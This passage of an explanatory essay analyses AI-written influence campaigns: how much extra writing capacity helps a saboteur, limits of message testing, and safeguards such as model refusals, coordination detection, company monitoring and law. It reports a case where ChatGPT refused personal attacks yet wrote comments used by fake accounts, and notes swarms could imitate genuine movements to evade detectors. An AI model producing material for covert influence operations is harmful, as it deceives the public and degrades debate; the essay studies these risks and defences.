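Language models also make it easier for everyone else to write. Suppose the village website publishes 100 notices a day, 4 of them by a saboteur, and each villager reads 20 at random. The average villager reads 0.8 of the saboteur's notices. If a language model lets the saboteur write 40, that rises to about 6. If everyone else also writes ten times as much, it falls back to 0.8. Something like this may be happening on LinkedIn. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an estimate by Pangram, a company that makes a tool for spotting AI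 text, that 41 per cent of long posts there showed signs of AI writing.

Readers who expect fake posts may become harder to fool, and Schroeder and colleagues mention growing scepticism as a possible counterweight. But sceptical readers may also stop believing real neighbours, or accuse them of being bots. Someone who only wanted to spread distrust might therefore benefit from having their fake posts exposed.

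A swarm could in theory improve by trying many versions of a message and keeping whichever got the best reaction. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of such tests. But a campaign needs a large enough audience to learn from them. If 2 per cent of readers reply to one message and 3 per cent reply to another, telling the two apart reliably takes nearly 4,000 views of each. An unknown account, unlike the owner of a large site, usually doesn't get that many views. Replies are also a poor measure of division, so even a campaign with a large audience might only learn to start arguments about trivial subjects.

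Finally, people already post plenty of divisive material. Participants in the Piccardi experiment saw about 17 hostile posts a day before researchers changed their feeds. A saboteur who wants Americans to fight about guns can already find plenty of angry posts to share, and a model would have to write something considerably more divisive to add much.

AI could make more difference in disputes that no propaganda office would have paid to study, such as a quarrel within a small town or a profession. There may be few existing posts to share about these disputes, so the ability to generate them matters more. It is also easier to reach everyone in a small group. But predictors have the least data on these disputes, and an outsider's mistakes stand out in a small community. Overall, distribution and feedback seem more limiting than writing, and whoever controls a large site's feed already has both.

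### Safeguards and their gaps

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this sometimes works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wouldn't help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. In the data centre campaign, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but did write the comments about electricity bills. A rule against such comments would be hard to justify, because many Americans sincerely hold the same view. The comments were deceptive because of who posted them, which no one could tell from the text alone.

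Bickley's proposed safeguards on ranking would mean restricting simulated tests of harmful messages as well as refusing to write such messages. The formula for the best of n drafts supports this, because halving the predictor's correlation with the truth halves the expected gain, whereas cutting the number of drafts from a million to a thousand reduces it by only a third.

Honest users request such tests too, so a company could reserve large simulations for people it has vetted, though this would slow honest research.

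No company can enforce such rules on a model that people run on their own computers. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small downloadable models could stay in character across a range of political views, and that their replies became more extreme when they had to argue back. He used another model to judge the replies and didn't test whether they persuaded or divided anyone. Still, he concludes that defenders should focus on detecting coordinated campaigns instead of restricting access to models. The unusual consistency of the accounts in these campaigns might help defenders detect them.

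Schroeder and colleagues also favour looking for coordination because it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true. They propose constant monitoring with public audits, warning labels on suspicious posts, and ways for people to prove they are human without revealing their names. Each has weaknesses. A swarm could learn to imitate a genuine protest movement, and detectors could flag real movements by mistake. Sites may also be reluctant to remove fake accounts that inflate their engagement figures.

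AI companies can sometimes catch a campaign before the sites do. Anthropic's September 2026 report included nine influence campaigns, according to the radio station WDBO, which quotes the company as saying that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built". This works only if the operators use a monitored model and someone acts on the warning. In the United States, Drozdiak reports, the Trump administration has dismantled two government offices that tracked foreign influence, arguing that they curtailed free speech.

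Existing law deals mainly with deception and the duties of large platforms. The US government indicted the Internet Research Agency over a scheme in which, according to Arif and colleagues, employees posed as US citizens. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Neither approach would stop an American from using a model to find the most divisive true statement about their town and posting it under their own name.
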